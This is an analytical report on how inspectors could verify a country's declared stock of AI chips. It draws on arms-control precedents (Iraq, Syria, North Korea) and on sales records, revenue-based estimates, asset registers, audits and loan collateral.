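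Other governments had given UNSCOM documents on Iraq's purchases. In April 1995 UNSCOM reported that Iraq had failed to account for materials suited to a weapons programme, and that there was a high risk it had bought and used them for one. On 1 July Iraq admitted to an offensive programme but denied having put any agents into weapons. Hussein Kamel, a general with inside knowledge of the weapons programmes, then left the country, and in August Iraq admitted that it had put agents into weapons.

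The missing medium revealed the programme but not its size. The number of bombs could not be worked out precisely from the tonnes of medium, and the commission had no reliable figures for production or use. It never managed to draw up a biological balance.

Kamel's departure also led Iraq to hand over a large cache of documents, which embarrassed the inspectors. UNSCOM (1995) acknowledged that it had to revise some of its assessments. It later explained that it had generally reached its earlier favourable conclusions by accepting Iraq's declarations at face value.

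### Why secret destruction left permanent gaps

In March 1992 Iraq announced that it had secretly destroyed many of its undeclared weapons and components the previous summer. The Security Council had required destruction under international supervision. Without supervision, inspectors may know how much a state acquired but not how much it destroyed, so the state could keep items hidden by claiming to have destroyed them.

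Excavation worked for the missile engines because metal parts survive an explosion. It worked less well for warheads, and UNSCOM could find no remains of about 50 that Iraq said it had destroyed. Iraq also claimed to have destroyed 137 tonnes of missile fuel and 407 tonnes of oxidiser, the chemical that lets the fuel burn. It produced no documents to support either figure. UNSCOM cared about these liquids because only the banned missiles used them, so a hidden store would have suggested hidden missiles.

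Some claims of destruction turned out to be false. Iraq said it had blown up or melted down nearly all its imported engine components in 1991. In 1996 it admitted that it had kept the most important ones until the spring of 1992, when it supposedly destroyed those in secret too. By then the inspectors had little reason to accept an undocumented claim, and they could not count components that had been melted.

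Errors in the record of past use had the same effect. In July 1998 an inspector found a document implying that Iraq had used about 6,000 fewer chemical bombs in the 1980s than it had declared. Iraqi officials took the document back. If the document was right, up to 6,000 more bombs could have remained in 1991, and UNSCOM's accounting for chemical weapons had started from a wrong number.

In August 1998, Iraq demanded that UNSCOM either show that Iraq still held banned items or declare it disarmed. UNSCOM refused because Iraq controlled the information needed to determine which was true. That was a sound reason not to declare Iraq disarmed, but a gap in the accounts is weak evidence of a hidden stock, as the governments that misjudged Iraq in 2002 and 2003 later learned.

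A state could create the same problem by scrapping chips before its declaration date without recording their serial numbers. Its claim to have destroyed them might well be true, but inspectors could do little to confirm it from shredded circuit boards.

### Syria: a known omission that took years to find

Syria joined the Chemical Weapons Convention in September 2013 and declared its programme to the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW). It then amended the declaration repeatedly as inspectors raised questions.

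The OPCW's *Progress in the Elimination of the Syrian Chemical Weapons Programme* (2026) confirms the destruction of all 27 declared production facilities and of all the declared chemicals shipped out of Syria in 2014. But since 2014 the OPCW has reported 26 outstanding issues with Syria's declaration and has resolved only seven. The other 19 involve potentially large quantities of undeclared or unverified agents and munitions. In July 2020 the organisation's Executive Council gave Syria 90 days to declare its remaining weapons and resolve the outstanding issues. Syria did neither, and in April 2021 the member states suspended some of its rights.

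For about ten years, inspectors had good grounds to call the declaration incomplete but could not locate what was missing. That changed after the Assad government fell in December 2024. The new authorities gave OPCW teams full access to sites and personnel, according to Global Issues' *UN hails new era of cooperation over Syria's chemical weapons stockpile* (2025). Syria had declared 26 locations, and the OPCW had information on more than 100 others that might have been involved in the chemical weapons programme. By May 2026, its teams had visited more than 20 places and interviewed former weapons experts, and Syria had handed over 37 boxes of documents.

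That month the inspectors found dozens of undeclared bombs and rockets. Some of the rockets were of the type used in the August 2013 attack on Ghouta, near Damascus, according to Arab News' *What the discovery of Assad-era chemical weapons means for Syria*. In August, OPCW teams verified the destruction of 42 undeclared aerial bombs (Asharq Al-Awsat, *OPCW Praises Damascus Authorities for Addressing Legacy of Assad-Era Chemical Weapons*, 2026). This was the first such effort since 2014, according to Al-Monitor's *Syria destroys 42 bombs in chemical stockpile purge* (2026). On 26 November, Syria announced the destruction of a first chemical missile under OPCW verification (Shatta, *La Syrie démantèle l'héritage des armes chimiques*, Syrian state news agency, 2026).

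Progress has been slow even with a willing government. Seventy-five undeclared cylinders disappeared from a site near Aleppo after Syria had told the OPCW about the location, and the army opened an investigation. Security threats halted work in the country for several weeks in spring 2026. The new authorities also lack equipment and expertise, and they have to account for a programme that their predecessors ran in secret. In May 2026 the OPCW still could not consider the declaration accurate and complete. A government that did not know about some of the chips in its country would face a milder version of this problem.

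### Which methods would work for chips

Uranium and plutonium are unusually easy to track because they are rare and radioactive (Baker, 2023, *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties*). They also carry traces of how they were made, and one sample from North Korea's declared plant pointed to undeclared operations. An inspector can read the serial number on an H100, but nothing in the chip shows how many others its owner bought.

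A material balance like the one for South Africa's enrichment plants would also work less well for chips, because the number of working chips a factory gets from each silicon wafer varies with the quality of production. Inspectors could use wafer records to estimate output, but only in a country that makes chips.

Imported missiles are the closest precedent. Like AI chips, Iraq's Scuds were separate manufactured objects with serial-numbered parts, and their foreign maker kept records. But the Soviet Union had sold them all to one government, whereas AI chips pass through server builders, cloud companies and distributors.

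UNSCOM failed to account for 2 of Iraq's 819 missiles, or 0.24 percent. The same rate in a declaration of 500,000 chips would leave about 1,200 unexplained, and a chip inspectorate would probably do worse. However, a greater share of the chips should be available to inspect, because chips last until they fail or their owners scrap them, while most of Iraq's missiles had been fired before anyone counted them.

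Nobody has yet tried these methods on a national declaration of chips, so the last column of the table is a judgement.

| Method | Earlier use | Value for a chip declaration |
|---|---|---|
| Isotope analysis | North Korea's plutonium and waste | None |
| Material balance across a plant | South Africa's uranium | Limited to chip-making states, and uncertain because yields vary |
| Supplier's deliveries, matched by serial number | Iraq's imported missiles | High for foreign-made chips, but lower after resale |
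| Purchases of supporting goods | Iraq's growth medium | Moderate; servers, network equipment and cooling systems could reveal an omission but not its exact size |
| Satellite images | North Korea's suspected waste stores | High for large data centers, low for small sites |
| Examination of remains | Iraq's missile engines | High if serial numbers survive, otherwise very low |
| Interviews and internal documents | Iraq after August 1995, Syria after 2024 | High, but dependent on the state's consent or on a defector |

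Baker is fairly optimistic about verifying chips. He found no known major failure in the strongest nuclear verification systems, and he argues that, with enough preparation, the main challenges of verifying AI treaties would be no worse than those that states managed in nuclear arms control. But his case relies on verification features built into the chips, and these would help little with older chips that lack them. He also notes that the IAEA's earlier system, designed around declared facilities, repeatedly failed to detect undeclared ones. Inspectors working from a first declaration of chips would face much the same difficulty in detecting undeclared chips.

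### How far inspectors depended on cooperation

Inspectors needed little cooperation to show that a declaration was wrong. North Korea let them sample material at a plant it had declared, and the laboratory results and American satellite images revealed problems with its declaration. Foreign governments' records were enough to undermine Iraq's denial of a biological programme. The OPCW identified most of the outstanding issues with Syria's declaration while the Assad government was still in power.

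Inspectors needed far more cooperation to learn what was missing from the declarations. North Korea never provided it, and the quantity of its undeclared plutonium remained unknown. UNSCOM obtained its best documents only after Kamel left Iraq, and the OPCW found Syria's bombs only after the government changed. By Kelley's account, Iraq eventually cooperated extensively on nuclear inspections in 2003, and the IAEA was able to document thoroughly that no nuclear programme remained.

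Cooperation from chip suppliers could partly replace cooperation from the declaring state, as the supplier's help did for the Scuds. This would help most if the state had bought its chips from foreign companies whose governments wanted the declaration checked. If the state's own companies had made the chips, as Huawei does in China, inspectors would be in a position closer to UNSCOM's with Iraq's home-built missiles, and would need the state's help even to establish how many chips had been made.

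## How far can sellers' records reconstruct what a country has acquired?

Unlike Iraq's imported Scuds, most AI chips pass through several companies on their way to a data center, and no single company sees the whole route. Procurement reconstruction, or working out from past records what a state bought, made or received, would therefore require combining files that different firms keep for their own purposes.

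### The paper trail of one chip

Nvidia designs the H100, and TSMC manufactures it. TSMC is a Taiwanese foundry, a company that makes chips to other companies' designs. A server maker such as Dell or Supermicro then usually builds the chips into servers, often eight at a time, and sells the servers to a customer or a distributor. Nvidia also sells complete servers, but a 2023 estimate put these at only 20 percent of its data-center revenue, according to the chip sales *Methodology* of Epoch AI, a research group that publishes estimates of the world's AI chips.

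The table shows what an inspector could normally learn from each kind of record.

| Record | Usual holder | What it can show | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Production and packaging records | Foundry | How many chips of each design left the factory | Lead only to the designer |
| Serial numbers | Designer and server maker | Which chip went into which server | Of little use if either firm's list is missing |
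| Invoice | Each seller in turn | Buyer, quantity, price and date | The buyer may resell |
| Shipping address | Server maker or distributor | Where the goods first went | May be a warehouse or a freight agent |
| Warranty and repair record | Server maker or designer | Who had the chip later, and where | Covers only chips that someone sends for service |
| Export licence | Exporting government | Approved buyer, destination and quantity | Permission to ship does not prove delivery |

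An inspector with only Nvidia's invoices might learn that a batch of H100s went to Supermicro. To trace one of those chips further, the inspector would need Supermicro's list of which chip went into which server, and then the invoice and delivery note for that server. Each resale adds another company whose records the inspector would need, and that company may be in a country with no duty to help.

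Warranty records can show where a chip is years after its sale, but they are probably least useful for smuggled chips, which matter most. *How Much Compute Does China Have?*, an April 2026 analysis in ChinaTalk, a newsletter on Chinese technology, notes that Nvidia would not service large clusters of smuggled chips, so their owners have little reason to contact the company.

Custom chips pass through fewer companies. Google designs its own TPU accelerators, and the American company Broadcom arranges their manufacture. Google presumably still owns all the TPUs made up to the end of 2025, so there were no distributors to trace.

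### Turning revenue into chips

Outsiders can't see these files, so they work from company accounts. The usual method takes two steps:

units = (revenue × the model's share of revenue) ÷ average price

H100e = units × (the model's peak 8-bit speed ÷ the H100's)

Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales*, a public database, uses this method for Nvidia and AMD. One example is the H20, a slower chip that Nvidia designed for China to comply with American export controls. Nvidia reported $102.3 billion of revenue from computing products between February 2024 and January 2025, and Epoch AI attributes about 13 percent of that, or $13.3 billion, to the H20. Press reports put the chip's price between $12,000 and $15,000. Epoch AI uses a range of $10,000 to $15,000, with a central figure of about $12,200. One H20 equals about 0.15 H100e by ChinaTalk's conversion.

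| Assumed price | H20s sold | H100e |
|---|---|---|
| $10,000 | 1.33 million | 199,000 |
| $12,200 | 1.09 million | 163,000 |
| $15,000 | 0.89 million | 133,000 |

The estimated count is inversely proportional to the assumed price, so if the true price is 10 percent higher than the analyst assumed, the true count is 9 percent lower than the estimate. Each percentage point of error in the H20's share of revenue changes the estimate by about 84,000 chips.

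Analysts quoted by Reuters estimated that Nvidia shipped about a million H20s in 2024 for more than $12 billion, which fits the middle row. This agreement provides only limited support for the row, because Epoch AI drew on the same report when it chose its price range.

Estimating chip counts from revenue is harder when the chips are sold in servers. By one estimate, a complete server with eight H100s sells for about 38 percent more than the chips alone, so an analyst who divided server revenue by the price of bare chips would count about 38 percent too many. Epoch AI handles this by widening its price ranges. AMD reports its AI chips and ordinary server processors as one figure, so analysts also have to guess the split.

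TPUs have no market price. Epoch AI estimates what one costs to make and adds Broadcom's profit margin, which gives about $12,000 for the TPU v7, the newest model in its estimates. A semiconductor research firm put the same chip at $8,000. At that price, the same revenue would imply 50 percent more chips.

### How large the errors are

In late 2025, Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, disclosed shipment figures that gave outsiders a rare chance to test the method. Excluding sales to China, the company had shipped 4 million chips of the H100's generation, called Hopper, and 3 million of the newer Blackwell generation. Epoch AI's model had estimated 4.3 million and 2.54 million, respectively. The two errors nearly cancel, so the model's total number of chips is only 2 percent too low. Because a Blackwell chip has the computing capacity of roughly 2.5 H100s, the shortfall in total capacity,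 measured in H100e, is larger, at about 7 percent.

Huang's slide showed 6 million Blackwells because he counted the two pieces of silicon in each chip separately. An inspector who missed this would have expected to find 3 million more chips than existed.

The results were much worse for Amazon, which rents out its own Trainium chips rather than selling them. In January 2026 Epoch AI estimated that Amazon had 2.5 million Trainium2 chips. It based this on satellite images and company statements about two large sites, and on rough guesses about those sites' share of the fleet. The following month Amazon disclosed a figure of 1.4 million.

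Epoch AI estimates its uncertainty by running each model many times with prices, shares and revenues drawn at random from plausible ranges. It reports the median and the range that contains 90 percent of the results. The top of that range is usually about twice the bottom, so a central estimate of 500,000 chips would typically come with a range of about 330,000 to 750,000. That is far too wide to reveal that a state declared 500,000 chips and hid 50,000 more. Public estimates could catch a gross omission, but detecting one of 50,000 chips would require the sellers' private records.

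Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* explains that the ranges are correlated. If Nvidia sold more chips than analysts think, all of its main customers probably hold more as well. Two owners' ranges can therefore overlap even when there is little doubt about which owner has more.

### The 15.7 million that outsiders could trace

*How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026), published in July by the nonprofit Existential Risk Observatory, uses the ownership data to examine how much of the world's stock could be hidden. It reports that Epoch AI had traced 15.7 million of 20.2 million chips, or 78 percent, to an owning company.

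The paper calls its units chips, but they are almost certainly H100e. Epoch AI's *Changelog* (2026) equates a million H100e with about 5 percent of the cumulative total, which implies a total of about 20 million H100e. The paper's figure of 1.12 million "chips" for Chinese owners also fits H100e better than a count of physical chips. ChinaTalk estimates that China bought about 1.5 million H20s alone, while Chip Briefing's *Weekly* (2026) quotes an Epoch AI estimate of 1.16 million H100e for Chinese companies at the end of 2025.

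Confusing chip counts with H100-equivalents (H100e) can greatly overstate or understate a country's computing power. Nearly 7 million H20s would be needed to provide a million H100e. The roughly 800,000 TPUs that Broadcom shipped in the third quarter of 2026 provided 2 million H100e, according to Epoch AI's *AI chips*.

The chips described as traced were assigned to owners by estimate, and nobody followed them from the factory. Epoch AI's *Methodology* for the ownership data starts from Nvidia's statements that its largest cloud customers account for about half of its data-center revenue. It divides that half among companies using analysts' estimates, then checks the shares against each company's investment spending. Microsoft, for example, is estimated to account for about 21 percent of the revenue. Other methods cover particular owners, such as power data for CoreWeave, which rents out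 AI chips.

The 15.7 million seems to be the total held by seven companies. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* puts the combined holdings of Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle at 71 percent of the world total, or about 14.3 million H100e. Adding 0.85 million for CoreWeave and 0.55 million for xAI gives 15.7 million.

That leaves 4.5 million H100e. Koopmanschap and Barten attribute 1.12 million of these to China and 3.36 million to other owners. They suppose that researchers could trace much of the 4.5 million too, leaving "on the order of a million" unaccounted for. They treat that figure as a rough upper limit on the largest hidden cluster but offer no calculation for it.

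Reaching a million would require identifying the owners of about 70 percent of the 3.36 million, even if every Chinese chip counted as traced. That might be feasible, since Tesla has disclosed 120,000 H100e and dozens of smaller cloud companies could presumably disclose what they own. But Epoch AI knows of no comprehensive breakdown of these holdings. It also assigns the Chinese chips to Chinese buyers as a group, without naming the companies, and inspectors checking a Chinese declaration would have to find those chips.

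A million is also small compared with the errors in the data. In April 2026 Epoch AI found that it had not subtracted Oracle's Nvidia chips from the "other" category, which had inflated the category by about a million H100e. Its totals leave out several smaller chip designers, which could together add about 2 million, and its range for smuggled chips extends to 1.6 million. Koopmanschap and Barten's million is a reasonable guess at what would remain unexplained after a determined search, but it is too low as an upper limit, for which 4.5 million would be a safer starting point.

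These figures describe the stock at the end of 2025 and will go out of date quickly. The computing capacity that chip makers sell each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. At that rate, sales in 2026 alone would exceed the entire 20.2 million.

### Why the bill may go to the wrong country

Knowing who owns the chips does not show where they are. By Koopmanschap and Barten's count, Epoch AI had matched 78 percent of the world's AI chip stock to an owner but only 15 percent to a particular data center, though it had searched only for large data centers.

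Nvidia books a sale when it delivers to its immediate customer, which is often a server maker. Suppose a cloud company registered in Singapore orders servers from a Taiwanese assembler for a data center in Malaysia, and rents them to a Chinese developer. Nvidia bills the assembler in Taiwan, and the assembler bills the cloud company in Singapore. If the agreement assigns chips to the country where they are located, Malaysia should declare these chips, but neither invoice lists Malaysia as the buyer's country.

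The problem is common enough to distort a national total. ChinaTalk's central estimate is that Chinese users can access about a million H100e in data centers abroad, more than twice what China has lawfully imported. Even the H20, which Nvidia designed for China, can end up elsewhere. Nvidia sold about $500 million worth to a customer outside China in the last quarter it sold the chip.

Customs records track where goods are shipped rather than where they are billed. Epoch AI uses these records and domestic production data to estimate that 72 percent of the computing capacity sold since 2022 ended up in the United States and about 10 percent in China. But customs records can also miss the final destination. In *Trade data consistent with $3B of chips smuggled to China via Malaysia*, Juniewicz found that China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia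 recorded only $0.6 billion of exports.

### What the method gives for China

ChinaTalk applied the sales method to China, mostly with Epoch AI's data.

| Source | Units | H100e |
|---|---|---|
| Nvidia A100 | 198,000 | 62,000 |
| Nvidia A800 | 121,000 | 38,000 |
| Nvidia H800 | 116,000 | 116,000 |
| Nvidia H20 | 1,495,000 | 224,000 |
| AMD MI250X | 3,000 | 600 |
| AMD MI308X | 32,500 | 21,500 |
| **Lawful imports** | **1.97 million** | **463,000** |
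| Huawei Ascend 910B | 600,000 | 202,000 |
| Huawei Ascend 910C | 650,000 | 499,000 |
| Alibaba T-Head | 470,000 | 70,500 |
| Baidu Kunlunxin | 200,000 | 26,000 |
| Cambricon | 170,000 | 44,000 |
| Hygon | 160,000 | 26,500 |
| Five smaller makers | 195,000 | 37,000 |
| **Domestic output** | **2.45 million** | **904,000** |

The import figures are the more certain of the two, with a 90 percent range of 395,000 to 570,000 H100e. Export controls inadvertently made imports easier to estimate, because Nvidia designed the A800, H800 and H20 to satisfy successive American rules on sales to China. Analysts can therefore infer the destination of these chips almost entirely from the model name. But A100s were sold worldwide, and Epoch AI can say only that China probably bought between 10 and 20 percent of them before the controls began in 2022.

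The H20 makes up 76 percent of the imported chips but only 48 percent of their capacity in H100e. The second figure may undervalue the H20 because H100e is based on peak speed and leaves out the chip's fast memory, which ChinaTalk says arguably makes it better than an H100 at running trained models.

The estimate for domestic output has a wider range, from 560,000 to 1.1 million H100e. ChinaTalk attributes most of the uncertainty to how fast the chips are, especially Huawei's, and some to how many were made.

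### Records that the declaring state controls

Cambricon, a Beijing chip designer listed on the Shanghai stock exchange, shows how good a domestic seller's records can be. Its annual report for 2025 lists 127,673 chips produced and 117,436 sold, but these totals combine large Siyuan 590 accelerators with small chips for other devices. Epoch AI estimated that about 7,200 of the chips sold were small ones, by dividing their 2025 revenue of 3.4 million yuan by their 2024 price of about 471 yuan each. That leaves about 110,000 Siyuan 590s, sold at an average of 58,760 yuan ($8,500), which is close to the market prices in press reports.

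Cambricon's report also shows that the company made about 10,000 more chips than it sold. A sales estimate would leave out these unsold chips, but any in a maker's warehouse on the declaration date belong in the national stock.

Huawei publishes nothing comparable. The US Commerce Department estimated its 2025 output at 200,000 Ascend chips, while the research firm Bernstein estimated 700,000 and SemiAnalysis, a semiconductor research firm, estimated 805,000. Epoch AI estimates about 800,000. It suspects that the Commerce Department counted only chips made entirely within China, leaving out those with foreign memory or silicon from TSMC.

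Revenue can be used to roughly check counts of the chips Huawei sold. Its AI processors brought in $7.5 billion in 2025, according to Tom's Hardware's *Huawei braces for $12 billion in AI chip revenue* (2026). If it sold 800,000 chips, the average price was about $9,400, which is plausible next to Cambricon's $8,500 for a slower chip. A count of 200,000 would put the average at $37,500, more than Nvidia charged for an H100, so that count looks too low to include everything Huawei sold.

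However, the revenue figure presumably also comes from Huawei. When Nvidia's sales match a Chinese declaration, an inspector has two sources with different interests. But a government that controls a chip maker can probably also influence its foundry, customers and auditors, and so make all their records match the declaration. Cambricon's accounts are good evidence today partly because no treaty gives anyone a reason to falsify them, so inspectors should give more weight to reports published before negotiations began than to later ones.

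They could also look for inputs from abroad. Each accelerator needs a certain number of stacks of high-bandwidth memory, so the supply of stacks limits the number of chips. The news outlet Forkast reports that about 13 million stacks would in theory let Huawei produce at most 1.6 million dies (the pieces of silicon in a chip) for its Ascend line. Three companies outside China supplied most of the world's high-bandwidth memory in 2026, and their records would help to test such a ceiling. Epoch AI considers memory the main limit on Huawei's production for now. But Huawei also uses stockpiled and smuggled memory, and Chinese factories are expanding their output, so foreign records will cover less of the supply each year.

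Factory capacity gives a looser limit on chip output. SemiAnalysis' *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp* estimated that SMIC, the foundry that makes most of China's advanced chips, could process 45,000 advanced wafers a month by the end of 2025, and that Huawei's chips would need at most 20,000 of them. An inspector who knew only SMIC's capacity could not rule out that Huawei had made far more chips than it declared.

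### What American licences add

Export licensing creates records that the declaring state does not hold. Since January 2026 the US Bureau of Industry and Security, which administers American export controls, has reviewed sales of certain chips to China case by case. Forkast reports that exporters must meet six conditions, including independent laboratory reviews and caps on shipments. Epoch AI's *AI chip components documentation* adds that exporters of Nvidia's H200 must show that the sales will not reduce supply to American customers. Inspectors could compare the laboratory reports and running totals of shipments with a declaration if the US government agreed to share them.

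Licences can also overstate what arrived. Nvidia had received licences to sell H200s to Chinese customers, but by the end of January 2026 it had not shipped any.

The bureau issued an interim final rule in November 2026, which *No Red Flags* (Nanos, Patel and Sherman, 2026) discusses alongside bills that would go further. For a first declaration, a new licensing rule adds evidence only about exports made under it. It cannot create records for the nearly 2 million foreign chips that China had already bought lawfully. It also won't record sales that nobody submits for approval, and Nanos and colleagues say that restricted Nvidia chips drawing more than 1.5 gigawatts have ended up in China.

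### Spot-checking private sales files

Chip sellers are unlikely to give an international body a complete list of their customers and prices. Inspectors could still learn a lot from a sample if the seller could not alter its files to suit their questions. To prevent this, each seller might first deposit a sealed copy of its full sales file, or a digital fingerprint that would expose any later change. An auditor could then check that the sales in the file add up to the revenue in the company's published accounts, since deleted sales would leave some revenue unexplained.

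The inspectors would next pick serial numbers at random, open only those entries, and ask the declaring state to produce the chips. If a share u of the chips in the file is undeclared, the chance of picking at least one of them in n draws is

P = 1 − (1 − u)ⁿ

The state in the earlier example holds 550,000 chips and has declared 500,000, so 9 percent are undeclared. A sample of 50 serial numbers would have a 99 percent chance of including at least one from a hidden chip. If the state had hidden only 1 percent, the inspectors would need a sample of about 300 for a 95 percent chance.

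This works only if the seller's records place the hidden chips in that country. Diverted chips would be recorded under another country, so inspectors would have to sample the maker's worldwide sales. To have a 95 percent chance of picking at least one of 50,000 hidden chips among 20 million, they would need to sample about 1,200 serial numbers and trace each chip to wherever it was. Some of those chips would have failed or changed hands without a record, and inspectors could not easily tell them from hidden ones.

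It would be easier to work backwards from the declared sites, where inspectors could read the chips' serial numbers and look them up in the seller's records. If Nvidia had recorded one of the chips as sold to a company in a third country, inspectors would have reason to trace that company's other purchases.

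## What do owners' asset registers and accounts show?

A seller's records end with the sale, but a company that buys AI chips has to keep track of them afterwards. It lists them in a fixed-asset register, an internal record of the equipment it owns. Each entry normally gives the purchase date, cost and location, and eventually the date of disposal. Accountants add up the entries to produce the totals in the company's published accounts.

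Company accounts leave out most of the useful detail because they combine assets into totals. Microsoft's *Form 10-K* (2026), its annual report to American regulators, has one line for "servers, network equipment, and software", which stood at $215.9 billion in June 2026. The asset register behind that line should show which machines Microsoft has and which buildings they are in.

Inspectors would therefore want the register itself, and could use the published total to test it. If an owner deleted some servers from the copy it handed over, the remaining entries would no longer add up to the audited figure. But auditors may accept a figure that is wrong by a few billion dollars. By a common rule of thumb, they tolerate errors of up to about 5 percent of pre-tax profit, which for Microsoft would be $8.3 billion. If an installed chip costs $40,000, including its share of the server and network,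 that is the cost of about 200,000 chips. The 50,000 hidden chips in the earlier example would have cost $2 billion, which is below that limit.

### Tracing a sample in both directions

*Build readiness through auditing success* (Heflin, DeBenedetto and Scarlett, 2020) describes how the US Army's auditors test equipment records in two directions. In a "book-to-floor" test, they pick entries from the register, find the items and check their data plates against the entries. This shows whether the listed equipment exists. In a "floor-to-book" test, they pick items they can see in a unit's area and look for them in the register. This shows whether the register is complete.

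A chip inspector could do the same in a data center. The inspector might choose a server from the register that the owner bought in March 2024, go to the hall and row listed in the entry, and read the serial numbers of the server's eight chips. The inspector would also choose a running server on the floor and look for it first in the owner's register and then in the national declaration. The declaration has to be checked too because a company may keep a good register for its accountants while its government leaves some of the entries out of the declaration.

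Floor-to-book testing can't cover a building that inspectors haven't been told about. To find equipment there, they would do better to start from invoices, preferably the supplier's copies, and ask the buyer to produce the register entry and the machine. According to the accounting firm Patron Accounting, equipment can be missing from a register because the company booked the purchase as a running cost, such as repairs, or because a site received the goods without anyone recording them. In both cases, there should still be an invoice for the purchase.

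Some of the Army's problems would probably recur with chips. Wrong serial numbers have been among its greatest problems. Some of its larger systems had a data plate on every component but none for the whole system. Chip owners may have the opposite problem, because a register can list a rack of 72 chips as a single item. Inspectors would then need the server maker's parts list to find out which chips the rack contains. The Army audits also covered only items that cost more than $250,000. That threshold would exclude an eight-chip server if each chip cost $30,000, for a total of $240,000.

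Fifteen business days before a visit, the Army learns which register entries the auditors have chosen. This notice is meant to be too short for anyone to recreate missing documents, but it seems far too long for a state under suspicion. Inspectors could also borrow two practices from the Department of Defense's *Guidance for Performing Inventory Counts* (2015). In a blind count, the counters do not know the recorded quantity, so they cannot adjust their results to match it. Cut-off procedures keep goods from moving during the count. A data center could keep running, but its owner would have to stop moving chips in or out around the declaration date.

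Inspectors should find asset registers in many countries, though their quality will vary. Indian auditors must report on whether a company keeps proper equipment records and physically checks the equipment, according to TaxGuru, and the *Asset Verification Tool* of Kenya's National Treasury sets out a similar yearly check for public bodies. The consultancy Kroll argues in *Fixed Asset Controls and Reporting* that most organisations control disposals very poorly, so their books overstate what they have. If an inspector cannot find a listed server, the owner may have kept poor records or may have moved the server elsewhere.

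### What large owners publish

The table compares public figures for two of the largest owners. Meta's figures come from a results statement by Meta (2025), a note to its accounts titled *Commitments and Contingencies* (2026), and edgar.tools' *Meta Platforms, Inc. PP&E Disclosure*.

| Public figure | Microsoft | Meta |
|---|---|---|
| Servers and network equipment, at original cost | $215.9 billion in June 2026, including software | $98.0 billion in December 2025 |
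| Same line a year earlier | $132.8 billion | $68.4 billion |
| Assumed life of a server | 2 to 6 years | 5.5 years |
| Signed leases that had not begun | $329.1 billion in June 2026, mainly for data centers | $182.9 billion in March 2026, for data centers and some network equipment |
| Other commitments | $194.1 billion of purchases, mainly for data centers | $237.7 billion, mostly for rented cloud capacity, servers and data centers |

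None of these lines includes a chip count. The commitments are more useful for predicting growth in a chip stock than for checking its current size, since Microsoft expects to pay $169.0 billion of its $194.1 billion in commitments by June 2027.

Companies sometimes volunteer better figures. Amazon reported with its first-quarter 2026 results that it had received more than 2.1 million AI chips in twelve months, over half of them its own Trainium chips. CoreWeave disclosed having 53,000 AI chips at the end of 2023 and 250,000 a year later. Such fast growth can strain a company's records. CoreWeave's *2025 Annual Report* acknowledges "material weaknesses" in its financial controls, meaning flaws that could let a serious error go unnoticed. Its chip records may still be accurate, but inspectors would have good reason to check a larger sample there than at Microsoft.

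### From server spending to a number of chips

Without a disclosed count, an outsider has to convert money into chips:

chips = (increase in server assets × share spent on AI systems) ÷ cost per installed chip

The server line in Microsoft's accounts rose by $83.0 billion in the year to June 2026. Epoch AI estimates that Nvidia's GB200 racks cost less than $50,000 per chip, including networking, and assumes that CoreWeave pays $30,000 to $40,000 or more. The companies do not disclose how much they spend on AI systems, so the AI shares of spending in the table below are guesses. The last column assumes that every chip is a Blackwell, worth 2.5 H100e.

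| Case | Share spent on AI systems | Cost per chip | Chips | H100e |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 50% | $50,000 | 0.83 million | 2.1 million |
| Middle | 65% | $40,000 | 1.35 million | 3.4 million |
| High | 80% | $30,000 | 2.21 million | 5.5 million |

The highest count is 2.7 times the lowest, and the true range is wider. The $83.0 billion is what Microsoft added minus what it retired. If it retired $10 billion of old equipment during the year, it added $93 billion, and every count in the table should rise by 12 percent. Some of the money went to software, which would lower the counts. The counts also cover Microsoft's servers worldwide, so they are of little use for estimating the stock in any one country.

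Epoch AI estimates that CoreWeave added between 237,000 and 258,000 chips in 2025. The estimate starts from disclosed chip counts and the power capacity of the data centers, which give a much narrower range than spending alone could.

Capital spending is more useful for checking an estimate reached in some other way. Epoch AI first assumed that Meta accounted for 11 percent of Nvidia's data-center revenue in 2025, as in 2024. That implied that Nvidia's share of Meta's capital spending had fallen during an AI boom, so Epoch AI raised the figure to about 13 percent. It made a similar adjustment for Oracle, whose capital spending was about half of Meta's. Oracle leases its data centers and spends the "vast majority" of its budget on equipment, so each dollar it spends probably buys more chips than Meta's.

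An accounting decision can change reported spending without changing what a company builds. In July 2026 Microsoft began assuming that its buildings last 25 years instead of 15, according to PYMNTS's *Microsoft Extends Data Center Lifespans to Soften AI Buildout Costs*. As a result, more of its future data center leases will count as operating leases, which its capital spending figure excludes.

### Old chips and write-offs

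Depreciation spreads the cost of a machine over its expected life. If a company buys a server for $300,000 and expects it to last five years, it charges $60,000 a year against its profits. After five years the server's book value is zero, though it may still work. CoreWeave expects chips of Nvidia's Ampere generation, which came out in 2020, to run alongside the newest models. An inspector who worked from net book value would miss fully depreciated chips that still work, but their original cost stays on the books until someone records a disposal.

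The yearly depreciation charge is also a poor guide to the number of machines, because it depends on how long the owner assumes they will last. When Meta lengthened the assumed life of its servers to 5.5 years in January 2025, it expected its depreciation for the year to fall by $2.9 billion, though it had the same servers. Amazon shortened the assumed life of some servers from six years to five, according to edgar.tools.

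In late 2024, Amazon also retired some servers early and took a charge of about $920 million, according to the copy of its annual report at CapEdge. Such a charge reflects the value left on the books, so a company could scrap thousands of fully depreciated servers without reporting one. Inspectors would need the individual disposal entries, with serial numbers and the buyer's or recycler's receipts. The Department of Defense's *Commanders Audit Readiness Checklist* also calls for checking that equipment removed from the books has supporting papers. These papers can be forged, so a receipt does not prove that the chips are gone.

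### Lenders, insurers and tax offices

CoreWeave pays for much of its growth with loans backed by its equipment and customer contracts. It closed a $2.6 billion loan of this kind in August 2026, according to the lenders' law firm (Latham & Watkins, 2026). At $40,000 per chip, that would pay for about 65,000 chips. The loan runs for about five years but the customer contracts average only three, according to Kirkland & Ellis' *Kirkland Advises CoreWeave on $2.6 Billion Loan Facility* (2026), so the lenders are relying on the chips to keep earning money after the contracts end. CoreWeave reported that an earlier $8.5 billion facility is non-recourse, which generally means that the lenders can claim only the pledged assets if the borrower defaults.

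Lenders whose loans are secured by AI chips have good reason to demand a list of the chips, with serial numbers and locations, and to check it. The list would be valuable to an inspectorate because a borrower is tempted to exaggerate its collateral, while a state that hides chips wants its stock to look small. If the list includes chips that are missing from the declaration, either the borrower has deceived the lender or the declaration is incomplete, and a visit could probably show which.

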